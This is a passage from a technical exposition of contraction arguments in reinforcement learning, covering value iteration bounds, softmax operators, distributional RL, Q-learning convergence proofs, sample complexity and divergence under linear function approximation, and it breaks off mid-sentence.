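The contraction argument goes back to *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953), which studied two players who repeatedly choose moves at the same time. Their moves determine a payment from one to the other and the probabilities of the next state. Each round ends the game with probability at least s > 0. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof in modern notation. The operator replaces the maximum with the amount that one player can guarantee against any opponent. If no payoff changes by more than δ, neither does this amount. Since the game continues with probability at most 1 − s, the operator contracts with factor 1 − s. A 1% chance of stopping in each round therefore gives the same contraction factor as γ = 0.99.

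In 1967 Eric Denardo generalized the fixed-point argument beyond any particular model and showed that it gives a unique solution to each problem in a whole class of decision problems. In *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas credits him with the general formulation in terms of sup-norm contractions and considers the results for discounted problems the best in the field.

### What γ costs

After k rounds, the error of value iteration is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Cutting this bound a hundredfold takes 7 rounds at γ = 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. A larger γ usually also means a larger initial error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Starting from zero, 66 rounds then guarantee an error below 0.01 at γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.99 requires 917.

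We can use the a posteriori bound from Banach's theorem to decide when to stop. In round 5 of the machine example, the largest change was 1.27, so the remaining error is at most 0.9/0.1 times that, or 11.5. The true error is 11.1.

A smaller γ makes value iteration converge faster, but it can also change which policy is best. Repairing the machine is the best policy only if γ is above 2/3. Below that, value iteration converges to a policy of never repairing it.

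### Acting on values that are slightly wrong

In practice an agent usually has only an approximate table V̂, within ε of V* in every state, and acts greedily on it: in each state it picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted expected V̂. Let π be this greedy policy, so that TπV̂ = TV̂. Because V* and Vπ are fixed points of T and Tπ, the triangle inequality gives

‖V* − Vπ‖ ≤ ‖TV* − TV̂‖ + ‖TπV̂ − TπVπ‖ ≤ γε + γ‖V̂ − Vπ‖.

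The last distance is at most ε + ‖V* − Vπ‖. Solving for the loss gives

‖V* − Vπ‖ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 19.8, nearly 200 times the error in the values.

*Contractive Models* gives a two-state problem in which the loss is exactly this large. In the first state, the agent can stay, with a reward of −0.198 per step, or move to the second state, with a reward of 0 for the move and for every step after it. The correct value of both states is 0. Suppose that V̂ is 0.1 for the first state and −0.1 for the second. Staying then appears to be worth −0.198 + 0.99 · 0.1 = −0.099, and moving appears to be worth 0.99 · (−0.1) = −0.099. The two actions tie, so a greedy agent may stay. It then faces the same tie at the next step, and if it always stays, its total discounted loss is 0.198/(1 − 0.99) = 19.8.

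Planning further ahead helps if the agent carries out the whole plan. An agent might compute an exact plan for m steps, with V̂ as the value of the final state, follow it to the end and then repeat it. *Contractive Models* bounds the loss in this case by 2γᵐε/(1 − γᵐ), which falls from 19.8 for m = 1 to 1.9 for m = 10. More often, a program carries out only the first step and then plans again. Its policy is greedy on the table after m − 1 rounds of value iteration. The error of that table is at most γᵐ⁻¹ε, so the bound on the loss is still 18.1 for m = 10.

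Errors made during value iteration have a larger worst-case effect. If each round is off by up to ε, the table can end up wrong by ε/(1 − γ), and the loss from acting greedily on it can reach 2γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1,980. It is useless if rewards lie between −1 and 1, because the values of any two policies then differ by at most 200.

### Problems without discounting

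At γ = 1, the Bellman operator is still nonexpansive but no longer a contraction, because adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to every updated value. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) calls this case "substantially more difficult" and treats it as a limit of discounted problems. The same approach works for Shapley's games. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that these games have an undiscounted value, which is the limit of the discounted values, as recounted in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019).

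Without discounting, the machine earns 2 per step in the long run under the best policy. Value iteration eventually adds about 2 to both values each round, so they grow without limit. Their difference, however, goes 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125, 3.9375 and converges to 4, with the error halving each round.

The span seminorm captures this behaviour by measuring a table as its largest entry minus its smallest, so two tables that differ by a constant are at distance zero. The contraction of T in this seminorm depends on how much the next-state distributions of two states overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If it is at least ω for every pair of states and every choice of actions, T contracts with factor 1 − ω, or γ(1 − ω) with discounting. In the machine example, ω is 0.5. Convergence in the span determines the values only up to an additive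 constant. *An accretive operator approach to ergodic zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) examines when two-player games have solutions that are unique up to such a constant.

If the overlap is zero, even the span may not shrink. Suppose a process alternates between two states and earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If value iteration starts from zero, the difference between the two states' values goes 1, 0, 1, 0 forever.

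The span also explains why value iteration finds the right policy for the discounted machine long before it finds the right values. Whether to repair depends only on the difference between the two values, and repairing is better whenever this difference exceeds 3.33. The table from round 2 has a sup-norm error of more than 15, for which the sup-norm bound guarantees only that the greedy policy loses at most 276. But the difference in that table is 4.35, so the greedy policy is already optimal.

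Some undiscounted tasks end when the agent reaches a terminal state. If the agent is certain to reach one eventually under every policy, and there are finitely many states and actions, a weighted sup norm restores the contraction, much as a change of units did for the matrix A. Each state's weight can be the largest expected number of steps from there to the end under any policy. Each step lowers the expected weight of the agent's state by at least 1, so T contracts with factor 1 − 1/N, where N is the largest weight. If N is 100, the factor is 0.99.

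A single policy that never ends can give the undiscounted Bellman equation more than one solution. Suppose an agent can either stop, with reward −1, or wait, with reward 0, and face the same choice again. The Bellman equation is V = max(V, −1), and every V ≥ −1 solves it. The correct value is 0, but value iteration finds it only if it starts there. If it starts at 5, it stays at 5, and if it starts anywhere below −1, it moves to −1 and stays there.

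Even when value iteration converges to the correct values, it can be arbitrarily slow for undiscounted games, as *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* notes. A textbook from QuantEcon, a computational economics project, treats contraction as the exception outside the standard setting of discounted expected rewards. It builds its theory on monotonicity instead, which most of the other settings preserve.

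### Softmax

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value never finds out whether another action is better. Some programs therefore replace the maximum with the Boltzmann softmax, a weighted average of the action values x₁, ..., xₙ in which xᵢ is weighted in proportion to e^(βxᵢ). A large β brings the result close to the maximum, and β = 0 gives the plain average.

The softmax average can expand distances because its weights change with the values, unlike an average with fixed weights. With β = 1, the softmax of 2.4 and 0 is about 2.200, and the softmax of 2.5 and −0.1 is about 2.320. Each value changes by 0.1, but the result changes by 0.12. The softmax meets Blackwell's discounting condition but not monotonicity, because lowering the value of a poor action can raise the average.

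In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Asadi and Littman constructed a two-state MDP with γ = 0.98 in which the softmax operator has two fixed points for a range of β. At β = 16.55 they ran SARSA, a learning method that updates its estimates using the actions the agent takes. The estimates never converged, because random fluctuations kept moving them between the two fixed points.

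An even smaller problem shows how two stable fixed points can arise. An agent can stay, which earns 0.2, or leave, which earns nothing and ends the task. With γ = 0.98 and β = 1, the value of staying can settle at 0.52 or 9.98. At 0.52, the agent leaves 37% of the time, which keeps the value of staying low. At 9.98, it almost never leaves, so staying is worth nearly the optimal 10. Iteration from zero converges to 0.52. A third fixed point, at 2.99, is unstable.

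Asadi and Littman's replacement, mellowmax, is the logarithm of the average of e^(βxᵢ), divided by β. Its derivatives are non-negative and add up to 1, so it does not expand distances, and the resulting operator has a single fixed point. That fixed point may be far from the optimum. In the stay-or-leave problem, the value of staying under mellowmax is 0.44 with β = 1 and 7.95 with β = 16.55. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) finds that the softmax approaches the maximum faster than mellowmax as β grows, but that mellowmax does more to reduce the overestimation caused by taking a maximum over noisy values.

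### Distributions of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return instead of its mean. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) proved that for a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman operator contracts with factor γ in the largest Wasserstein distance over all states and actions. As with the paired SGD runs, we can let two versions of the process share the same reward, next state and next action. The reward cancels when we subtract one return from the other, and discounting multiplies the remaining gap by γ.

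The contraction factor depends on the distance used to compare return distributions. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. It is 1 between a guaranteed return of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1, and it is still 1 after a discount factor of 0.9 changes the returns to 0 and 0.9. In the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative distribution functions, *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning and Freedman's Inequality* (2024) gives a factor of √γ. At γ = 0.99, this factor guarantees a hundredfold reduction after 917 rounds, compared with 459 in the Wasserstein distance.

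The distributional Bellman operator is not a contraction in Wasserstein distance when it chooses the action with the highest expected return. In a counterexample from Bellemare and colleagues, a first state leads to a second, where a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.01 on average. Suppose an estimate puts the risky rewards 0.02 too low, at 0.99 and −1.01, and is otherwise correct. Its Wasserstein error is 0.02, but the safe action now looks better, so the next update gives the first state a certain return of 0 instead of a gamble between roughly 1 and −1. The error rises to 1 without discounting, or to 0.9 with γ = 0.9.

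This problem does not affect the mean returns, which still converge at rate γ. The distributions also converge if the optimal policy is unique, as *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts, but they may not if several policies are optimal. For example, if the risky action also has a mean of 0, some tie-breaking rules make the operator alternate between the two actions forever, and it then has no fixed point.

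C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues tested, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence because the Wasserstein distance cannot be minimised correctly from sampled transitions alone. The operator is not a contraction in this divergence, even for a fixed policy. C51 nevertheless reached a median score of 178% of a human baseline across 57 Atari games, compared with 79% for DQN, an earlier network that learns only mean returns.

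## Q-learning: convergence from noisy samples

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and expected rewards of every state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, lets a program learn the optimal Q-function without knowing them, by acting, observing what happens and adjusting its estimates. Because each observation is noisy, Banach's theorem alone doesn't prove convergence, but the proof still depends on the Bellman operator being a contraction.

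### One noisy step

The program keeps a table Q with one entry for each pair of state and action. When it takes action a in state s, it observes a reward r and a next state s′, and it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). For Q-functions, the Bellman operator for optimal choice is

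(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) max_b Q(s′, b),

which is exactly the average of the target over all possible rewards and next states. The entry therefore moves, on average, by α times (TQ − Q)(s, a). This average movement is zero in every entry only if Q is the fixed point Q*.

A single transition gives an unbiased estimate of the operator for Q-functions because the maximum is inside the expectation. The same method doesn't work for a table of state values, because the operator there takes the maximum over expected values, and a single transition gives no unbiased estimate of such a maximum.

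In the machine example from the previous section, γ = 0.9 and the correct values are 21.38 when the machine is good and 17.24 when it is worn. Running a good machine gives a target of 23.24 if it stays good and 19.52 if it wears. These targets average 21.38, but neither equals it, so even a program whose estimate is already correct moves away from it at the next step.

Each sample amounts to applying one of two operators. Under the first, a good machine never wears, and under the second, it always wears immediately. Both contract with factor 0.9, but the value of a good machine is 40 at the first operator's fixed point and 13 at the second's. Banach's theorem applies to repeated use of a single map, so it does not establish a limit for a random sequence of maps with different fixed points.

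### The conditions for convergence

Stochastic approximation, which solves an equation by small steps along noisy measurements of its error, deals with the noise by shrinking the steps. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q converges to Q* with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- The program stores a separate number for every pair of state and action.
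- The rewards are bounded.
- The program tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes at its successive updates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.

Step sizes of 1/n at the n-th update of a pair satisfy the last condition. If the step sizes had a finite sum, the initial error in the table might never disappear. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of an entry's initial error remains forever, even if the target is constant and correct. The condition on the squares keeps the total variance of the noise finite. A constant step size violates this condition, so the noise never dies out.

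How the program chooses its actions doesn't otherwise matter. It can act at random throughout and still learn the values of the best policy, which makes Q-learning an off-policy method. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinite repetition is a strong requirement, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the program's history into a card game. Each card records one experience: the state, action, reward, next state and step size. To take action a in state s, a player goes down through the deck to the first card with that state and action, and accepts it with probability equal to its step size. If the player rejects the card, they continue down to the next match. If they accept it, they receive the recorded reward and move to the recorded next state, with only the cards below left in the deck. A player who reaches the bottom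 receives the initial table entry for the state and action they were searching for. The Q-learning table is exactly the optimal Q-function of this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, and discounting makes the distant bottom of the deck irrelevant.

This argument is specific to Q-learning. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) gave a more general proof based directly on contraction. Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh were independently working on the same connection at the same time. Tsitsiklis also allowed unbounded rewards with finite variance, and parallel processors that work with outdated table entries.

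### Proof by shrinking ceilings

The classical proofs for stochastic approximation show that a smooth measure of error, such as the squared Euclidean distance, falls on average. But in general the Bellman operator contracts only in the sup norm. If four state-action pairs all lead to the same state and the discount factor is 0.9, an error of 1 in the value of that state's best action becomes an error of 0.9 in four entries, and the Euclidean length of the error grows from 1 to 1.8.

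A different problem with the sup norm is that noise with mean zero can raise the expected error. Suppose two entries are both too high by 1, and each target carries independent noise of +1 or −1. With γ = 0.9, in the worst case that contraction allows, a step reduces both errors only to 1 − 0.1α before noise. The noise then adds α to at least one of them with probability 3/4, so the larger error is 1 + 0.4α on average.

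Tsitsiklis avoids this by treating the noise in each entry separately. Let Δ = Q − Q* be the error, and let w be the difference between a sampled target and its average. Since Q* is a fixed point of T, an update changes the error of its pair to

Δ ← (1 − α)Δ + α[(TQ − TQ*)(s, a) + w].

The proof first requires a bound on the errors. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and every table entry starts within R/(1 − γ) of zero, the entries stay within that range, because R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ). No error can then exceed 2R/(1 − γ).

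Now suppose that from some time on, every error is at most D in absolute value. By contraction, TQ and TQ* differ by at most γD. For each pair, define two numbers that change whenever the program updates that pair:

Y ← (1 − α)Y + αγD, starting from Y = D,

W ← (1 − α)W + αw, starting from W = 0.

Induction shows that Δ always lies between W − Y and W + Y. The number Y falls towards γD because the step sizes have an infinite sum. The number W is a weighted average of past noise, and it tends to zero with probability 1 because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The error therefore eventually stays below any chosen level above γD, such as 0.95D when γ = 0.9. Since there are only finitely many pairs, the errors for all of them eventually stay below 0.95D, which becomes the new bound. Repeating the argument 90 times brings the bound below a hundredth of its original value, and further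 repetitions bring it as close to zero as we like.

For undiscounted problems, Tsitsiklis instead shows that the estimates lie between an upper and a lower table, which converge to each other because T is monotone. This version assumes that the estimates stay bounded and that T has a unique fixed point.

### The cost of a poor step-size schedule

The proof puts no limit on how long each ceiling lasts. Suppose there is one state and one action, with a known reward and no noise. Each update with step size α multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, step sizes of 1/n and 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) both satisfy every condition of the theorem, but reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates with the first and 990 with the second.

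Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour's 2003 bound on Q-learning's convergence time with step size 1/n contains the factor 2^(1/(1 − γ)), which is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. Later analyses avoid the exponential factor by using rescaled or constant step sizes.

### SARSA and fading exploration

SARSA replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the program takes next. It therefore learns the value of its own behaviour, including exploratory actions, and the limit of its estimates depends on how that behaviour changes.

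Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that SARSA converges to Q* under two further conditions: the program must keep trying every action in every state, and its policy must become greedy in the limit. The SARSA target is the Q-learning target plus γ[Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b)]. As exploration fades, the average of this extra term tends to zero, and a contraction with a vanishing disturbance still converges to its fixed point.

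One suitable rule is to act randomly with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. These probabilities tend to zero but have an infinite sum, so every action recurs infinitely often. With probabilities of c/n², the random actions would eventually stop. The c/n rule still explores very little. With c = 0.5, it takes fewer than four random actions on average in the first 1,000 visits to a state.

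If exploration continues at a constant rate, SARSA can still converge, but to a different table. If the machine's owner picks a random action in 20% of steps, the value of a good machine settles at 21.14 instead of 21.38. Singh and colleagues show that the limit describes the best policy among those that must explore at the given rate. Required exploration can change which action is best. In their three-state example with γ = 0.9, moving right from one state is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, moving left becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because moving right brings the agent closer to a serious mistake.

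This second result requires the probability of an action to depend only on its rank among the estimated values. Ranking the values and averaging them with fixed weights is nonexpansive. A softmax with constant β doesn't meet the requirement. Asadi and Littman used such a softmax in the SARSA run that moved between two fixed points.

### How many samples Q-learning needs

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts value iteration, which converges at a geometric rate, with sampled updates, which have only sublinear guarantees. The error from noise shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many samples.

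Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, determined how this cost depends on the problem. They study synchronous Q-learning, in which a simulator supplies one fresh transition for every state-action pair in each round. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that brings every entry within ε of Q* with high probability is of the order of

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

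where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The formula omits logarithmic factors and assumes ε ≤ 1. Twice as many states need twice as many samples, but raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 10,000.

With only one action per state, the power of 1 − γ is three instead of four, and no method can do better. With two or more actions, the best methods still achieve the third power, for example by estimating the transition probabilities and then planning with them. Li and colleagues use an MDP with four states to prove that Q-learning cannot achieve it.

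Q-learning can overestimate values because its targets use the maximum over noisy estimates. In one example, a state has two identical actions. If each estimate is too high or too low by σ with equal probability, independently of the other, the larger of the two is too high by σ/2 on average. The state usually leads back to itself, so the excess enters later targets and accumulates. At γ = 0.9, this feedback multiplies the excess by 7.5.

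Many problems need far fewer samples than the worst case. For the machine, we can estimate the number directly by treating the update as linear near Q*, where repairing a worn machine remains the preferred action. With a small constant step size α and γ = 0.9, the variance of the estimated value of a good machine settles at about 8.8α, while the initial error is multiplied by 1 − 0.1α each round. A standard deviation of 0.1 requires α ≈ 0.0011, and the initial error then takes about 47,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. Each round uses three samples, one for each state-action pair. At γ = 0.99, the same accuracy requires α ≈ 0.00011 and about 6.8 million rounds.

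This is about a 145-fold increase, not a 10,000-fold one. Only one transition in the machine example is random, and its two outcomes differ in value by about 4 at either discount factor. In the four-state example, the corresponding difference grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

A program that learns from one continuous run can't choose which pairs to sample. For this case, Li and colleagues replace |S||A| with 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps spent on the rarest pair, and add a term for the time the run takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. If the owner repairs a worn machine 1% of the time, 1/μ is 102, although there are only three pairs.

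### What a constant step size leaves behind

With a constant step size α, the estimates converge in distribution but keep fluctuating, much as SGD does around a minimum. Averaging the iterates over time removes the fluctuations, but the average still differs from Q*. According to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024), this bias is αB plus a remainder of order α², up to logarithmic factors, where B doesn't depend on α.

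Extrapolation can remove most of the bias. If one run uses step size α and another uses 2α, their long-run averages are approximately Q* + αB and Q* + 2αB, so twice the first average minus the second is approximately Q*. The update isn't differentiable where two actions tie, because the best action can change there. The paper's analysis has to deal with this, whereas the Gaussian approximation in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* assumes a differentiable update.

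### Single runs and undiscounted goals

An almost sure convergence rate describes how the error falls from some point in a run onward, with probability 1, while a high-probability bound usually concerns the error at one chosen time. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the first almost sure rate for Q-learning from one continuous run. Csaba Szepesvári published the only earlier almost sure rate in 1997, but it had no formal proof for samples from a single run.

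The paper also shows how uneven visits to states weaken the contraction when a program evaluates a fixed policy. If the rarest state accounts for a fraction d of the steps, the averaged update contracts by a factor of 1 − (1 − γ)d. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the factor is 0.999.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, extend the convergence proof to the undiscounted problem of maximising the probability of reaching a target. They assume that no policy can keep the agent among the non-terminal states forever. The Bellman operator then contracts in a sup norm weighted by the expected time to termination, similar to the norm for undiscounted tasks in the previous section. The weights appear only in the proof, so the program doesn't need to know them. In tests on a standard set of verification problems, a version that replays each episode backwards found the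 optimal values with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best previous method, which estimates the transition probabilities.

### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants such as Coq and Lean are programs that check every step of a formal proof. *CertRL* (2020) provides Coq proofs that value iteration and policy iteration converge for MDPs with finitely many states. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The proofs use the fact that the Bellman operator is a contraction, and they cover exact updates but not learning from samples.

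*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gave the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges on a continuous run, using Lean 4. The work was partly motivated by serious errors in published convergence proofs. One peer-reviewed paper contained a main result that its authors later reported was wrong.

The theorem that Lean checked covers finite sets of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a discount factor below 1. The program follows a fixed policy that can take it from any state-action pair to any other, and it doesn't cycle through the pairs with a fixed period. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Under these assumptions, the table converges to Q* with probability 1. A second checked theorem, for independent samples, allows any positive step sizes that meet the usual conditions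 on the sums.

Here the step size depends on the total time, not on the number of updates to each pair. This matches common practice but makes the proof harder. Earlier work in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle had formalised Aryeh Dvoretzky's general theorem on stochastic approximation. Zhang points out that applying it to this form of Q-learning would also require proving that the step sizes at each pair's own updates sum to infinity.

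Zhang's proof replaces the sup norm with a smooth p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute errors, instead of using shrinking bounds on the error. For n entries, the two norms differ by at most a factor of n^(1/p), which is close to 1 when p is large. The update is still a contraction in the p-norm if this factor is small enough. For three state-action pairs visited equally often and γ = 0.9, any p above about 33 works. To handle the dependence between successive samples, the proof groups updates into blocks and splits the noise in each block into a part with mean zero and a much smaller remainder. The proof uses Banach's theorem separately, to show that the visit frequencies converge to a unique stationary distribution.

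The restriction on ν comes from the proof method. A proof on paper already covers ν = 1, and other methods cover smaller values. The checked theorem gives no convergence rate, and it doesn't apply to SARSA or to Q-learning with a policy that changes as the table changes, such as the common policy of mostly taking the action with the highest current estimate.

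## Function approximation, divergence and target networks

The convergence theorems for Q-learning assume that values are stored in a table, which is practical only in small environments. Ten quantities with 100 possible levels each make 10²⁰ states. Most programs therefore use function approximation, which computes values from a formula or a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states. The Bellman operator is still a contraction, but the program usually can't represent its output exactly, and applying the operator and then fitting its output to the available functions may not be a contraction.

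### Projecting onto features

The simplest case is linear. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), a fixed list of numbers that describes it, and its estimated value is V(s) = φ(s)·θ, where θ is a vector of weights. For Q-functions, the features describe state-action pairs. The value tables that the program can represent form a linear subspace of the space of all tables.

The Bellman operator T usually takes a table out of this subspace. An obvious remedy is to replace TV with the closest table that the program can represent, where closeness depends on the training data. If d(s) is the share of the data that comes from state s, the size of a table is

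‖V‖_d = √(Σₛ d(s)V(s)²).

The projection Π maps each table to the closest representable table in this norm, as a weighted least-squares fit does. Projected iteration repeats V ← ΠTV, and its fixed points solve the projected Bellman equation V = ΠTV.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) notes that the projection is nonexpansive in this data-weighted norm. But the Bellman operator contracts by a factor of γ in the sup norm, so we can't multiply the two factors. The projection may expand distances in the sup norm, the Bellman operator may expand them in the data-weighted norm, and their composition may expand them in both.

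A program that learns from samples doesn't compute the projection. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, it changes all its weights at once:

θ ← θ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]φ(s).

This method is called temporal-difference (TD) learning when it is used to evaluate a fixed policy. Linear Q-learning has the same form but uses the largest estimated Q-value in s′ in place of V(s′). Lee and Lim (2026) show in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the average step of linear Q-learning is zero exactly at the solutions of the projected Bellman equation. Linear Q-learning and repeated application of the projected Bellman operator therefore have the same fixed points, but one can converge to such a point while the other moves away from it.

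### Data from the policy itself

The mismatch between norms disappears when a program evaluates a policy on data from that same policy. In the long run, d is then the stationary distribution of the policy: if the current state has distribution d, so does the next one. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

Σₛ d(s) [Σₛ′ P(s′|s)V(s′)]² ≤ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s)V(s′)² = Σₛ′ d(s′)V(s′)².

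Averaging over next states therefore never increases the data-weighted norm. Discounting then makes both the policy's Bellman operator Tπ and the projected operator ΠTπ contractions with factor γ in that norm.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy used this fact in 1997 to prove that linear TD learning on a continuous run converges with probability 1, given suitably shrinking step sizes. For the one-step method above, their error bound for the limit V̂ is

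‖V̂ − Vπ‖_d ≤ ‖ΠVπ − Vπ‖_d/(1 − γ).

The numerator is the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. Pythagoras' theorem gives a better constant. The error V̂ − Vπ splits into two perpendicular parts, ΠVπ − Vπ and V̂ − ΠVπ, and by contraction the second is at most γ times as long as the whole error. This improves the factor from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/√(1 − γ²), which at γ = 0.99 lowers it from 100 to 7.1.

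The bound barely limits the error in states that the policy seldom visits. An error of 100 in a state with weight 0.0001 adds as much to the data-weighted norm as an error of 1 in every state. The earlier bound on the loss of a greedy policy requires a small error in the sup norm, which this result doesn't guarantee.

### Two states that diverge

Suppose an environment has two states, both of which always lead to state 2. All rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. A single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so with weight θ the estimated values are θ and 2θ. The estimates are exactly right when θ = 0.

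An update in state 1 uses the target 0.99 · 2θ = 1.98θ and raises a positive weight by 0.98αθ. An update in state 2 has the same target but a current estimate of 2θ, so it lowers the weight by only 0.04αθ. If a share p of the data comes from state 1, the average change is

(0.98p − 0.04(1 − p)) · αθ = (1.02p − 0.04) · αθ.

This is positive whenever p exceeds 0.04/1.02, or about 3.9%. Above that share, the weight grows without limit from any nonzero starting value, and a smaller step size only slows the growth. With p = 99% and α = 0.1, applying the average update 100 times makes the weight more than 10,000 times larger.

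Exact projection doesn't help. The least-squares fit to the targets gives the new weight

θ′ = 0.99 · (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) · θ,

and at p = 99% each round multiplies the weight by about 1.94. One round from θ = 1 shows where the expansion happens.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Sup norm | Data-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| After the Bellman operator | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
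| After projection | 1.94 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 1.97 |

The Bellman operator shrinks the table slightly in the sup norm, but the projection then nearly doubles it. In the data-weighted norm, the growth comes from the Bellman operator, which nearly doubles the table before the projection shrinks it slightly. The fit is good in state 1, which supplies 99% of the data, but it extrapolates badly to state 2, and only state 2's value enters the next targets.

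Under its own policy, the program would stay in state 2 after the first step, and each update would then multiply the weight by 1 − 0.04α, shrinking it. The divergence therefore requires off-policy data. It also requires function approximation, because separate table entries would converge. Finally, it requires bootstrapping, which means computing targets from the program's own estimates, because every target would be zero if the program fitted complete observed returns instead. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning.

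Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample in 1995. A common version has seven states, eight weights, zero rewards and γ = 0.99. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, while the data come equally from all seven. The features are linearly independent, so the program can represent any set of values for the states, but the weights still grow without limit. All the states share one weight, so updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for the others.

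In Baird's example, the approximator can represent every table of values, so the projection changes nothing. Projected iteration is then ordinary value iteration for a fixed policy, which converges because it contracts with factor 0.99. The incremental updates still diverge. In the two-state example, both projected iteration and the incremental updates diverge.

### No solution, or several

Off-policy evaluation involves a linear equation, but in Q-learning the greedy policy changes with the weights, so the projected Bellman equation may have no solution or more than one. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that either can happen with a single weight if the training policy does not depend on the current estimates.

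A one-state problem is enough to show how. Let two actions have features 1 and 2, and let both earn the same reward and return to the same state, with γ = 0.99. The training policy takes the first action 99% of the time. For positive θ the larger estimate is 2θ, and for negative θ it is θ. If every reward is 1, the average update is proportional to

1.01 + 0.97θ for θ ≥ 0, and 1.01 − 0.03θ for θ < 0.

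Both expressions are positive throughout their ranges, so the equation has no solution and the weight rises forever. If every reward is −1, there are two solutions, at about 1.04 and −33.6. The first is unstable, because the weight diverges if it starts above that solution and tends to −33.6 if it starts below. At −33.6, the program's estimates for the two actions are about −34 and −67, although the true value of both is −100.

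The result changes if the program mostly takes the action with the higher current value estimate. When the rewards are 1 and the weight is positive, that is the second action. If all the data come from the second action, the weight settles at 50, which gives that action its correct value of 100.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives a condition under which linear Q-learning with a fixed training policy converges. The proof is again a contraction argument, showing that any two solutions of the averaged learning equation approach each other exponentially fast in Euclidean distance. In the version posted online in 2026, the condition compares the matrix of average feature products under the training policy with the corresponding matrix under greedy policies. The first must exceed 2γ² times the second for every possible weight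 vector. If the feature vectors of all actions have the same length, this is possible only for γ below 0.71. Melo and colleagues expect practical problems to meet the condition only rarely.

### Approximators that only average

Forbidding extrapolation can preserve the contraction. In 1995, Geoffrey Gordon proposed computing each new value as a weighted average of Bellman targets, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. Like the averages in the Bellman operator, these are nonexpansive in the sup norm, so applying them after the Bellman operator still gives a contraction with factor γ. Grouping similar states into bins is one example. Least squares doesn't meet Gordon's condition, since in the two-state example it turned two targets of 1.98 into an estimate of 3.88.

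Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, extends the idea to continuous states and to learning from a single continuous run. One averaging map K compresses a Q-function into a set of coefficients, and a second map Φ reconstructs a Q-function from them. If neither expands distances, then KTΦ is a γ-contraction with a unique fixed point. Its reconstruction q* satisfies

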